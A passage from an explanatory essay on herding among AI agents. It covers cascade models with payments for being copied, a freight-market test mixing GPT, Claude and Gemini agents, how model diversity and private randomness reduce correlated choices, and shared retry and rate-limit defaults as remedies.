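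Their second result concerns agents who are not yet copying. If A is already popular, later agents learn little from another choice of A and more from a choice of B, which would surprise them. An agent who wants to inform others should therefore demand stronger evidence for A than its own payoff requires, and still stronger evidence as A becomes more popular. This result assumes a condition on how signals are distributed, which many standard continuous distributions meet but the two-signal cascade example does not.

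Smith and colleagues illustrate the argument with a professor who writes on one of two research topics, L or H, before a student chooses between them. The right topic has a payoff of 1 and the wrong one −1. If H initially has a 30 percent chance of being right, and the professor's private signal can at most double the odds on H, a selfish professor always chooses L, so the student learns nothing from the choice. A professor who cares only about the student chooses H whenever its probability is above about 37 percent. By their formulas, this raises the student's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.43 but lowers the professor's own from 0.40 to 0.28. The professor loses more than one student gains, but helping many students might justify the loss.

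Selfish agents would need a reward to behave this way. Smith and colleagues design payments under which an agent earns more if the next agent copies it, much as citations reward researchers. The payments have to depend on the current public belief, because a flat payment for being copied would push agents toward the popular option.

Caring about others does not always prevent herds. *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) shows that agents who want one another to choose correctly may still each act as if only their own choice mattered, provided they expect later agents to do the same. A herd then forms as usual. An operator who wants agents to lean against popular options may therefore have to give them an explicit rule as well as a concern for others.

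Neither model includes congestion or complementarity. Under moderate congestion, agents who avoid crowds already reveal some of their signals, so they need such a rule less. When agents benefit from matching each other, one that leans against the crowd loses that benefit and reduces it for everyone else.

### Different models and private randomness

Mixing models reduces similar behaviour only if the models make different choices. In the freight market, a mix of GPT, Claude and Gemini agents ended with 41 percent of first choices going to the top three carriers, compared with 46 percent for GPT agents alone. This difference could be due to chance. On the first day, all three models most often chose the same carrier.

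Even when agents are divided among completely unrelated models, the number choosing each option can still vary a good deal. Suppose 1,000 agents choose between two options with equal probability, and copies of the same model have a pairwise correlation of 0.2. If all the agents use the same model, the standard deviation of the number choosing one option is about 22 percent of the population. Dividing the agents equally among three models with no correlation between them lowers the standard deviation to 13 percent. If every agent used its own random number to choose, it would be 1.6 percent.

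Private randomness therefore works better than model diversity against congestion, but only if agents use it, and the stronger model in Chong and colleagues' test seldom did. Randomness does more harm than model diversity when agents need to match, because two agents that each toss a fair coin to choose between two options will agree only half the time. Mixing models and raising their temperature had a similar drawback in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment.

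Operators may also have little reason to adopt these remedies. A firm that switches to a less accurate model bears the whole loss in accuracy, while the benefit of diversity goes mostly to others. An agent that is biased against a popular option gives up some of its own expected payoff. In the retry example, a program that retries immediately while everyone else waits gets through at once, but if all 1,000 do so, the rush returns. By contrast, a driver choosing between two equally crowded roads neither gains nor loses by tossing a coin, provided enough other drivers do the same.

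One solution is to build the remedy into software that operators already share. According to *Retry behavior*, AWS's software kits retry with growing random delays unless a developer opts out. A service can also cap each user's requests, or choose among requests at random when too many arrive, which works even if every agent runs the same model and none cooperates.
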